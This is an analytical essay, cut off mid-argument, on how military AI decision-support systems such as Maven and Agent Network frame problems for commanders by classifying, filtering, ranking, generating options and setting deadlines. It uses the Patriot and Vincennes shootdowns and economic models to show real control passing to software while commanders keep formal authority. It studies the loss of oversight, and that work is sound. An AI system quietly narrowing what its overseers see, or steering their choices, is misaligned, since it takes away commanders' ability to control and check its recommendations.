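# Delegating military decisions to AI systems: how commanders lose control when AI frames the problem

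## How commanders decide and where AI enters

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, find and rank targets, and draft plans. Most of this software consists of decision support systems, which process data and give military decision-makers assessments, rankings or recommendations, but do not themselves use force. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace decision support back to the 1970s in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Early systems used decision trees that specialists had written by hand. Current ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and some include large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An officer still has to approve a strike or a plan, but much of the decision takes shape well before that point.

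### Command, authority and intent

US joint doctrine, which applies to all the services, defines command as the lawful authority that a commander holds over subordinates through rank or assignment. This authority is the right and power to judge, act and give orders. It comes with responsibility, and a commander answers to the next commander up for whatever the force does or fails to do. The Army's main manual on the subject, *Mission Command* (2019), also emphasizes a person's role. Its definition of command and control, which the Army reproduced in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, begins with "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander".

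Commanders delegate much of their authority to subordinates. Delegating means deliberately giving another party the power to decide within stated limits, while remaining answerable for the result. A division commander may let a brigade commander choose when to cross a river, but still has to answer for it if the crossing fails.

The commander's intent keeps delegated decisions consistent. It is a short statement of why the operation is happening and what result the commander wants. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* traces the idea to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, who gave subordinates an overall purpose and left the method to them because war had become too confused for detailed central control. The Air Force describes intent as covering "what must be accomplished—not how". This style of command is called mission command, and it depends on subordinates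 understanding the commander's purpose, so that they can depart from a failing plan without waiting for new orders.

### Planning an operation

Commanders plan with a staff divided into sections such as intelligence, operations and logistics. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this arrangement back 200 years to Napoleon. The Army calls its main procedure the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process* lists its seven steps as mission receipt, mission analysis, development of courses of action (worked-out plans for a given problem), war-gaming, comparison, approval and orders production. The joint process is nearly identical, judging by the steps in The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*.

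Before any of this, somebody has to decide what the problem is. In an unfamiliar situation, Army planners can use a separate method for this, called the Army design methodology. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* covers it in the opening chapter. A small group of planners describes the current situation, the situation the commander wants, and the obstacles between the two. Doctrine calls for the commander to lead this work in person, more than any later part of the process.

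In mission analysis, the staff studies the order from above to identify the stated and implied tasks, the forces available, the limits on what those forces may do, the enemy's likely behaviour, and the assumptions planners must make where facts are missing. The staff then proposes a mission statement. The commander approves or rewrites it, then issues the commander's intent and guidance on what kind of plan to look for.

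The staff next develops courses of action, usually two or three. Each must be feasible, complete, suited to the mission and acceptable in the losses and resources it would involve, and must differ enough from the others to give the commander a real choice. Staff officers then war-game each one, playing out each move, the enemy's probable reaction and their own reply.

The staff compares the remaining plans by scoring them against criteria, often in a weighted table. Suppose plan A scores 3 for speed and 1 for protecting the force, and plan B scores 1 and 3. With equal weights, they tie at 4. If speed counts double, A wins 7 to 5, and if protection counts double, B wins by the same margin. The commander can set the criteria and weights, though in a busy headquarters the staff often proposes them.

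The staff recommends a plan at a briefing, and the commander may accept it, change it, or reject everything and send the staff back to work. Once the commander approves a plan, the staff writes the order. The commander therefore decides at a few points, and the staff does nearly all the work in between. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) presents the procedure as a way for staffs to create the conditions for a commander to decide well.

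### The targeting cycle

Targeting, which means choosing what to strike and by what means, has its own cycle within the larger plan. Joint doctrine divides this cycle into six phases.

| Phase | Who traditionally does the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | Commander and planning staff | Commander |
| Target development | Intelligence analysts find, check and nominate targets | Commander, or an officer acting for the commander, approves the list |
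| Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists match weapons to targets and estimate harm to civilians | Nobody yet; the staff prepares a recommendation |
| Decision and force assignment | Operations staff, with legal advice | Commander |
| Mission planning and execution | The unit that will strike | Officer with authority to approve the engagement |
| Assessment | Analysts judge the damage | Commander, on whether to strike again |

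The cycle takes days for targets on a fixed list, such as bridges or depots. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the timeline for planning a day's air sorties has long been 72 hours, and suggests that decision support is a reason to revisit it. For a target that appears without warning and may soon move, the cycle is compressed: find it, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, engage, assess. The people involved are much the same, but they have minutes or hours.

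### What the systems in use do

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, and its lead contractor is the data-integration company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description. The system takes in drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and analysts review these detections. A user who selects one gets a ranked list of aircraft or other assets that could strike it, with time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user can order the strike and watch the result on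 the same screen.

Maven does much of the target development and capabilities analysis in the cycle, and it supplies the pictures for assessment. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work had previously taken "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. An assessment cited by CSIS found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This compares exercises with a real campaign, so it is a better guide to how much staff work has moved into software than to the quality of the targets. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but its figures cover only speed and staff numbers.

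Language models came to Maven later. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's geospatial intelligence agency, has said they can find patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, and develop possible courses of action. The last two tasks belong to the planning staff as much as to the targeting cell. Anthropic's Claude supplied these functions until 2026, when the Pentagon, in a contract dispute, told its vendors to remove it.

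Maven's use has spread beyond specialists. According to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, partly because of the war in Iran. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

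The Pentagon unveiled a newer programme, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. It uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Department of War's official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project. The department stresses that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

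In Maven's basic workflow, a user picks a detection and asks what could hit it. Agent Network's agents instead run continuously and present options to a commander who may not have asked for any. The announcement does not explain how the agents choose which findings become options. Supervision may also be thin elsewhere in the department. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence security official outside the programme said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and the outlet reported that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

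GenAI.mil is a much more ordinary product, and it reaches far more people. It is a web portal, open since December 2025, where service members, civilian staff and contractors use commercial chatbots. It first offered Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, has also offered versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Each user submits a question or a set of files and receives text, which they may pass on. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT's version is for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes an official who said that some 1.7 million people had used the portal by September 2026, about half a million of them nearly every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure. The portal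 handles only unclassified material, but the Pentagon plans to offer the same kind of model on its secret and top-secret networks. Although the portal is not targeting software, writing is much of a staff officer's job, and a commander who reads a staff paper may have no way to tell which parts a model drafted.

Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, has put planning agents into the Pacific and European commands. The agents take hours to build simulation scenarios that once took specialists weeks. *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an item in the trade outlet Breaking Defense, reports that, in a test, teams with the agents finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. The item promotes a guide from the vendor Scale AI and does not name the organisation that ran the test, which is reason for some caution about the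 figure.

The U.S. Army's research laboratory has an experimental system, COA-GPT, that generates several courses of action for staffs to consider. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, says it is fast and reduces staff workload, but warns that numerical models leave out morale, leadership and the enemy's capacity to do something new. In the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, researchers describe communicating intent to machines as a major scientific hurdle, and they have leaders direct the agents by drawing on a shared map. Moltke, by contrast, could count on officers who had trained together. CSET adds that better software will not remove all uncertainty, because the data hold no certain answer to questions such as what the enemy will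 do.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. A decision support system only makes recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support. Wood and colleagues show that an objection to one type of military AI often fails against another, and they want people to stop debating "AI" in general.

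They also place decision support within US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat decisions, a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Software gathers and sorts raw intelligence for the first two stages, then generates and ranks courses of action for the third.

Three common phrases describe the human's role in such a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the system's proposal before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system is running. Maven and Agent Network both keep a human in the loop for the strike.

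However, the phrases developed in discussions of weapons, and they describe the last step best. Nobody approves each comparison that an agent makes while it scans intelligence feeds. An analyst can reject a wrong yellow box but may never notice a vehicle that the model failed to box. A headquarters can therefore have a human in the loop for every strike but not for much of the work that led to it.

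Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example of how these parts work together. Analysts ask an AI system to identify and prioritise targets in an area. Its agents combine intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians, and return a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. A targeting analyst picks a high-priority target and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then shows that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The system returns a revised plan with a warning that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. The plan then goes to the authorising commander and a military lawyer, who have to weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

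A human commander makes the serious choice of whether to approve a strike. By then, software has put the target near the top of a list, paired it with a weapon and estimated the harm to people nearby. The commander sees one plan on the screen and has perhaps a few minutes to review it. The software's earlier steps may therefore limit what the commander can still decide.

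## What it means for an AI system to frame a problem

Problem framing means settling what the situation is, what counts as success, which options to consider and how long there is to decide. In a headquarters without AI, the commander and staff do this together. A decision support system frames part of the problem whenever its output settles one of these matters before an officer has thought about it. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a programmer might hide low-confidence detections on a map just to make the map readable.

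### Six operations

Framing consists of six operations, each of which software can do: classifying what is there, filtering what people see, ranking it, generating options, choosing the measure of success and setting the deadline.

A long tube on the back of a lorry could be a rocket or a drainpipe. Once a vision model classifies the lorry as a rocket launcher, analysts and planners work out how to respond to a launcher.

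Filtering removes items before anyone sees them. If a map displays only detections with a confidence above 70%, a launcher detected under netting at 65% does not appear, and nothing on the map shows that a detection was left out.

Ranking puts the remaining items in order. An analyst with time to check thirty detections will never reach the four-hundredth, so a low rank can have the same effect as a filter. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a case from a training exercise in which Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, helped to play the enemy. His team's AI system was monitoring hotel cameras for a member of the other side, who slipped out of a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. Nothing had malfunctioned, but the system ranked that camera's feed below better matches because neither the lowered head nor the disguise fitted what the model had learned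 to look for. After another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and spotted an uneven walk. Talbert offers the episode as an illustration, not proof.

Software can also generate the options. For a chosen target, Maven lists only aircraft that could hit it, so an officer has to think of alternatives, such as watching the target or sending a patrol, unaided. A staff short of time may not add its own courses of action to those that a planning tool such as COA-GPT generates.

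To compare options, somebody has to choose a measure of success. If the software scores plans only on speed and fuel, a plan gets no credit for sparing a bridge the brigade will need next week. Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, warn in *Losing the Loop* that AI-supported decisions often favour what people can measure, such as efficiency, over what they can only understand in context. They add that the data systems behind a decision may also supply the information about its effects. A commander may then infer that a strike worked when nobody has observed the result directly.

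A deadline frames the problem more simply, by ruling out slower options. An estimate that a vehicle will drive off in four minutes, for example, rules out waiting for a drone that is ten minutes away.

The operations affect one another. If software classifies a radar track as an incoming missile, the crew has very little time and few possible responses, whereas they may have time for a radio call if it classifies the same track as an aircraft.

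None of this is a fault in itself, since no commander could read everything that Maven takes in, and human staffs also filter and rank. Framing determined a particular decision if the commander would have chosen differently had the system presented something else, with the facts and the commander's values unchanged.

### Options that never reach the commander

Talbert uses "triage trap" to describe a pattern in which AI filters the options before a commander sees them. He imagines aircraft with minutes of fuel left and a screen full of structures and heat signatures. The AI highlights one building, having already discarded the competing interpretations, so the commander's task is to approve that target rather than choose among several.

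Talbert thinks military doctrine misses this trap because it governs who may decide and how commanders delegate, and assumes that commanders can see their options. He also considers the trap more an institutional problem than a software one. A headquarters that rewards speed and apparent certainty will narrow its own choices, and AI lets it do so faster. His remedies concern what systems must display and when officers should slow down, and are discussed later with other design measures.

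Talbert's evidence for the trap is limited. Besides the hotel exercise, he relies on contested reporting about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, and on older cases that he says only partly fit. His essay explains how options can disappear but gives no indication of how often this happens. Even in the extreme case, where a commander sees only one target, the commander can still refuse to strike it.

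Annett and Giordano make the more modest claim that decisions are "partially determined" by the focus, scope and tenor of what an AI system presents. This can happen whether the screen shows five options or one, since order and emphasis also have an effect. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* makes the point in terms of choice architecture, the way a set of choices is arranged. A system that controls the number and variety of choices people see can steer them towards choices they would not have made independently, often without their noticing.

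An earlier essay, *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), treats the same process as a weapon. Annett wants the Pentagon to recognise the decision space, the set of options a decision-maker can see and choose from, as something to fight over. AI would help one side filter information, sequence options and commit faster, leaving the other side fewer good responses. An enemy can try this too. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real equipment, and the attacking side lost about half its force. An enemy who learns what a ranking model scores highly can influence what appears at the top of the list.

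### A building with four possible uses

In a hypothetical example of the test, a commander is considering a strike on a building. The intelligence supports four possibilities, and the commander has a rough sense of how good or bad a strike would be in each case, with doing nothing valued at 0.

| What the building is | Probability | Value of striking it | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command post | 0.55 | +10 | +5.5 |
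| Store | 0.20 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Clinic | 0.15 | −60 | −9.0 |
| Empty | 0.10 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.00 | | −4.1 |

Suppose the screen shows only "command post, 55%". With no other possibility to weigh, the commander treats the remaining 45% as the chance of a harmless miss. Striking then looks worth 5.5, against 0 for not striking, so the commander strikes.

A second screen lists all four possibilities. Striking is now worth −4.1, so the commander does nothing. The change is due to the clinic. Without its −9.0, the total would be +4.9.

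A third screen adds the option to keep watching. Suppose watching has no penalty of its own and reveals what the building is, but leaves only a 60% chance of still being able to strike the command post. The commander would strike only a confirmed command post, so watching has an expected value of 0.55 × 0.60 × 10 = 3.3, which is higher than that of either striking now or doing nothing.

The commander makes three different decisions about the same building, with the same values each time. Each screen contains only true statements, and the commander chooses sensibly from what is on it.

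The filter and the list of options also interact. Adding the option to watch to the first screen would not help, because watching is worth only 3.3 and striking appears to be worth 5.5. The commander also needs to know about the clinic to see why watching is worthwhile.

The recommendation also depends on how the software measures success. If it recommends the option with the highest score, and its designers valued a strike on a clinic at −10 instead of −60, striking scores 3.4 and narrowly beats watching. Bad framing can also make a force miss a good target. If the software wrongly estimates that the occupants will leave before anyone can identify the building, it removes watching from the options. A commander who knows about the clinic then does nothing, and the command post may escape.

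Real commanders rarely have such neat numbers. An experienced one might look at the first screen and ask about the other 45%, which would undo much of the framing's effect. But answering takes time, and someone in the headquarters has to be able to do it.

### How framing differs from bias and from error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite visible evidence against it. A commander who reads "clinic, 15%" on the second screen and still follows the recommendation to strike shows this bias. The first screen gives the commander no evidence of a clinic to ignore. Talbert separates the two problems because they need different remedies. Teaching officers to be sceptical of recommendations helps when they have something to compare a recommendation with, but it cannot by itself show them a clinic that the screen omits.

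Anchoring is the influence that the first proposal or number a person sees has on their later judgment. Suppose the commander first reads "command post, 55%", and an analyst then reports that new images lower the figure to 30%. An anchored commander still acts as though it were about 50%, giving the old figure too much weight despite having seen the new one. A later section covers experiments with officers that measured automation bias and anchoring.

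The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used "framing" in a narrower sense. In their well-known 1981 experiment, participants chose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. Most preferred a programme certain to save 200 people over a gamble on saving everyone. When the first programme was instead described as certain to leave 400 people dead, most preferred the gamble, though the outcomes were identical. Wood and colleagues cite this work when they warn that decision support may undermine careful judgement. In the building example, a screen could read "85% likely not to be a clinic" instead of "15% likely to be a clinic". A commander unaffected by wording would treat the two alike, but would still strike after seeing the example's original screen, which doesn't mention the clinic.

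Framing also differs from data error, in which the input is false. For example, an image carries the wrong coordinates, or a sensor registers an object that does not exist. Framing can go wrong even when the input is correct, if the software sorts an accurate measurement into a badly drawn category. Better sensors reduce data errors, but they do not change the categories, thresholds and lists that people have built into the software.

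One incident can involve several of these. Two cases that predate the current generation of AI show how hard it can be to separate them.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system whose software classifies radar tracks by their flight path and other features. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile.

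The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) covers the first case. On 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power.

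The software's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no wide picture of the airspace to check the symbol against. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the jet changed course.

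This case fits the definition of framing well. The radar was following a real aircraft, but the software classified it as a missile. That classification gave the crew a deadline and permission to fire. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. If the symbol had meant "unknown aircraft", the crew would have lost their reason for firing.

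Talbert writes that the Patriot crews could see the relevant alternatives but trusted automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them. The Ministry of Defence's account of the Tornado case mentions no such observation, and much of it concerns information the crew lacked. On that evidence, the case is closer to the triage trap than Talbert allows. Automation bias may still have played a part, because the crew could have waited, and their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system.

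*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes the second case, which began with a data error. After the loss of the Tornado, units left Patriot in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look. Electromagnetic interference then produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor found a US Navy F-18 while searching for the missile.

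A better classification scheme might not have prevented this, since the track itself was false. Framing mattered at the next step, when the officer believed that preparing without firing was an option, but the system's mode had removed it. Hawley writes that automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

He also writes that a contractor's engineer told him that mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace. In 2003 its batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two of the eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Engineers had built an assumption about the kind of war into the software decades before the crews in Kuwait and Iraq had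 to use it.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system linked radar to computers and large displays. Accounts differ on whether Aegis mislabelled the airliner or the crew misread correct data.

Part of the confusion comes from the first official statements. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane was diving outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found instead that the plane was climbing inside the corridor.

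Fogarty's findings, in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), largely explain how the airliner was mislabeled. Aegis recorded a steady climb and a civilian identification code throughout the flight. A crew member entered the aircraft as "unknown-assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor then saw a military code appear briefly on a separate indicator and announced a possible F-14 fighter. That indicator did not automatically follow the aircraft an operator had selected. The supervisor had left it pointing at the Bandar Abbas airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member attached the tag "F-14" to the airliner's track on a large screen.

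People supplied the label, and Aegis displayed it. Crowe noted in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Fogarty thought Captain Will Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

The display still contributed to what happened. Its large screens gave a flat map of the area and could not show an aircraft's changing altitude. Altitude appeared on small readouts at individual consoles, which Rogers did not normally use, and his own screen was set to the gunboats. In the last half-minute before Rogers's decision, an operator reported that the aircraft was descending, although the operator's console would have shown it climbing. The air-warfare officer passed on the report without checking the readout in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the operator to unconsciously fit the data to the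 attack he expected. Crowe recommended finding a way to display "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought that the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive. He added that, without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it much the same way. Rogers had known about the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

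In a competing explanation, the computer played a larger role. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that Rogers asked about track number 4474, which the computer had first given to the airliner. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, but the computer had since reassigned the number to a different aircraft, and that aircraft was the one descending. A Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vicennes incident*, also examines swapped numbers as a possible cause of the confusion over the airliner's altitude.

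Fogarty's own timeline offers some support. The airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131 during the flight. About two minutes before the missiles struck, a crew member called up 4474 and briefly had data on an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 360. Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two aircraft shared the number 4131 on the data link, but this does not rule out the reuse of 4474. The dispute continued at least until 2009, when Reuben Pitts, who led the analysis of the ship's recordings, gave a talk at Johns Hopkins APL countering what he considered myths about the incident.

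If the track number was reassigned to another aircraft, Aegis gave Rogers accurate data about the wrong aircraft, and its designers share the blame for the report of a descent. The crew would still be responsible for the F-14 label.

People therefore did most of the framing on the Vincennes. Crew members classified the aircraft, and the deadline came from the distance to the coast and the range of the weapons. The software shaped the framing mainly through a screen that didn't show altitude. This case also only partly fits the triage trap, because one officer stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft was "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

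A second warning never reached him. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, David Carlson commanded the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, and the aircraft had not behaved like a fighter on his ship's radar. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that he judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had.

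## How the right to decide can remain while control passes to the system

Like Carlson, people often defer to whoever seems better informed, usually with good reason. But this habit can move control of a decision away from the person with the right to make it, even if that person signs every order.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A company's shareholders, for example, have limited control over its directors. The directors may depend on top executives, who often approve their divisions' projects without much scrutiny.

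Aghion and Tirole explain the separation between the right to decide and actual control by who has the relevant information. In their model, a superior and an adviser choose among several projects that look identical at first. Some are so bad that neither would choose a project without knowing more. Both investigate, and the superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the adviser with probability e. An informed adviser recommends the project they prefer.

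An informed superior ignores the adviser's recommendation and picks the best project, but an uninformed one accepts an informed adviser's proposal because it is worth more on average than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project is chosen. The adviser therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the superior is informed and e is the probability that the adviser is.

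The superior's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, where B is the value of the superior's preferred project and α measures how closely the adviser's aims match the superior's. If α is 0.5, the adviser's preferred project gives the superior half of B on average. Aghion and Tirole also subtract the superior's cost of investigating, which the figures below leave out.

Suppose the adviser is a decision support system with an e of 0.9. As the number of decisions grows, the commander has less time for each, so E falls.

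| Chance that the commander is informed (E) | Share of decisions the system effectively makes | Payoff per decision if α = 0.9 | Payoff per decision if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The commander signs every order in all three rows, but by the last row the system effectively makes four decisions out of five. If its aims closely match the commander's, the commander loses little of the payoff. If they match only half the time, the commander loses more than two-fifths. The system's share of decisions is the same in both cases, so good results do not show that the commander is still in control.

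This can happen even to a careful commander. In the model, the gain from being informed is (1 − eα)B, where e is the probability that the system finds a workable option, and a sensible commander investigates only as far as this gain justifies the effort. With B at 1 and α at 0.9, the gain is 0.46 if e is 60%. If an upgrade raises e to 90%, the gain falls to 0.19, so the commander has less reason to check the system.

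Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who can investigate a proposal only after receiving it, and who loses part of its value by waiting. They find that the shorter the opportunity lasts, the less thoroughly the superior investigates, and that a superior who trusts the adviser enough does not check at all. They had the life cycle of commercial products in mind, but a commander faces a similar problem when a vehicle is about to drive away. If the software also estimates when the vehicle will leave, its estimate influences how carefully the commander checks its recommendation.

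### Why a commander might accept less control

A commander may still gain overall by making more decisions. Suppose a headquarters has enough attention to inform the commander fully about eight decisions a day, however many are made. With ten decisions, E is 0.8, and with eighty it is 0.1. Even with α at only 0.5, the total payoff rises from 8.9 to 40.4, because each extra decision adds 0.45, though it is worse than a carefully considered one.

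Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisations are always somewhat overloaded, because people work harder on proposals when the boss is too busy to overrule them. Software does not put in less effort when a commander overrules it, so the only benefit of overloading the commander is that more decisions get made.

But it may matter for the people around the software. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes an economic model in which a firm may choose not to delegate to an AI system that outperforms its workers, because delegation gives the workers less reason to invest in their own judgement. An intelligence officer whose assessments rarely affect the outcome similarly has less reason to get better at making them. The commander would then have fewer people who could provide an independent check, and E would fall further.

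The arithmetic also assumes that the extra decisions are worth making. The eightieth target on a list is probably less important than the tenth. A more serious problem is that Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes the adviser's proposals are, on average, better than nothing. If some proposals do enough harm to bring the average value down to −0.2, each extra decision subtracts 0.18, and the total for eighty decisions is about −5. A commander who knew this would stop approving proposals without checking them. The danger is that a commander may think the average is positive when it is not, just as the screen made striking the building look worth 5.5 when it was worth −4.1.

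### How software differs from the adviser in the model

The adviser in Aghion and Tirole's model has interests, such as a better career or less work, but a ranking program may have none. The model still works if α describes how well the software's scoring matches what the commander would choose with full information. A mismatch can come from the designers' choice of measure, old training data, or changes in the war since somebody wrote the criteria.

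Some of the values in the software may come from its vendor. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) studied alignment training, which vendors use to steer a language model towards qualities such as safety and honesty. Park gave twenty business decisions, each with two options, to Meta's Llama before and after this training. The trained version was much less able to reverse its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to do so. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. In separate ranking tasks, the training also changed how Llama prioritised different stakeholders.

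Park calls this "stacked delegation", meaning that an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits somebody else has set. Users cannot undo the model's training by changing their prompts. The experiments covered management decisions and did not test the case of an armed force that controls its own model's training. The model's rigidity is partly deliberate, since a model that context can easily sway is easier to talk into a harmful recommendation. Even so, the Pentagon's chatbot portal runs on commercial models, so its users may be relying on priorities that no officer chose.

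In Aghion and Tirole's model, superiors always know whether they are informed, but framing can leave commanders unaware that information is missing, as it did the commander who saw only "command post, 55%". Suppose commanders believe they are informed about 80% of their decisions, but in a quarter of those cases they know only what the software displayed. E is then really 0.6, and the system effectively makes 36% of the decisions, twice the 18% the commanders would estimate.

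To be informed in the sense that the model requires, a commander needs a source that the software did not filter, such as a patrol's report or an analyst with access to the raw images. Reading the same screen more carefully would not solve the problem because, as Stanford FSI points out, oversight may be illusory if the human relies on the same inputs as the machine.

A commander can also demand proof. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the recipient can verify, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. If one of the candidate projects may be harmful and the adviser has hard information, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the adviser rules out the harmful project. A commander could likewise refuse every strike until someone shows evidence that the building is not a clinic. As a standing rule, this would work even when no clinic appears on the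 screen, but not if the only evidence is a confidence score that nobody in the headquarters can check.

### Setting the agenda

An adviser who chooses which proposals a person receives can also gain control over that person, even if the person fully understands each proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied this in local referendums on public spending. A body such as a school board proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set in advance by law.

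Romer and Rosenthal assume that the body making the proposal, the agenda-setter, wants the largest possible budget and knows what voters will tolerate. Voters accept anything at least as good for them as the fallback. The setter therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept, which may be well above what most voters want. The setter can get a larger budget when the fallback is worse for voters.

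The same reasoning applies to a commander choosing how much force to use, on a hypothetical scale from 0 to 10. Current patrols put the status quo at 2. The commander prefers 5 and considers plans worse the further they are from it in either direction. The software's scoring method counts destroyed targets and gives its highest score to a plan at 9.

The commander's ideal is 5 and the status quo is 2, so the commander will accept any plan up to 8. If the software presents only a plan at 8, the commander approves it, because 8 is as far from 5 as 2 is, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that a tie goes to the proposal. The commander has used the right to decide but is no better off than under the status quo.

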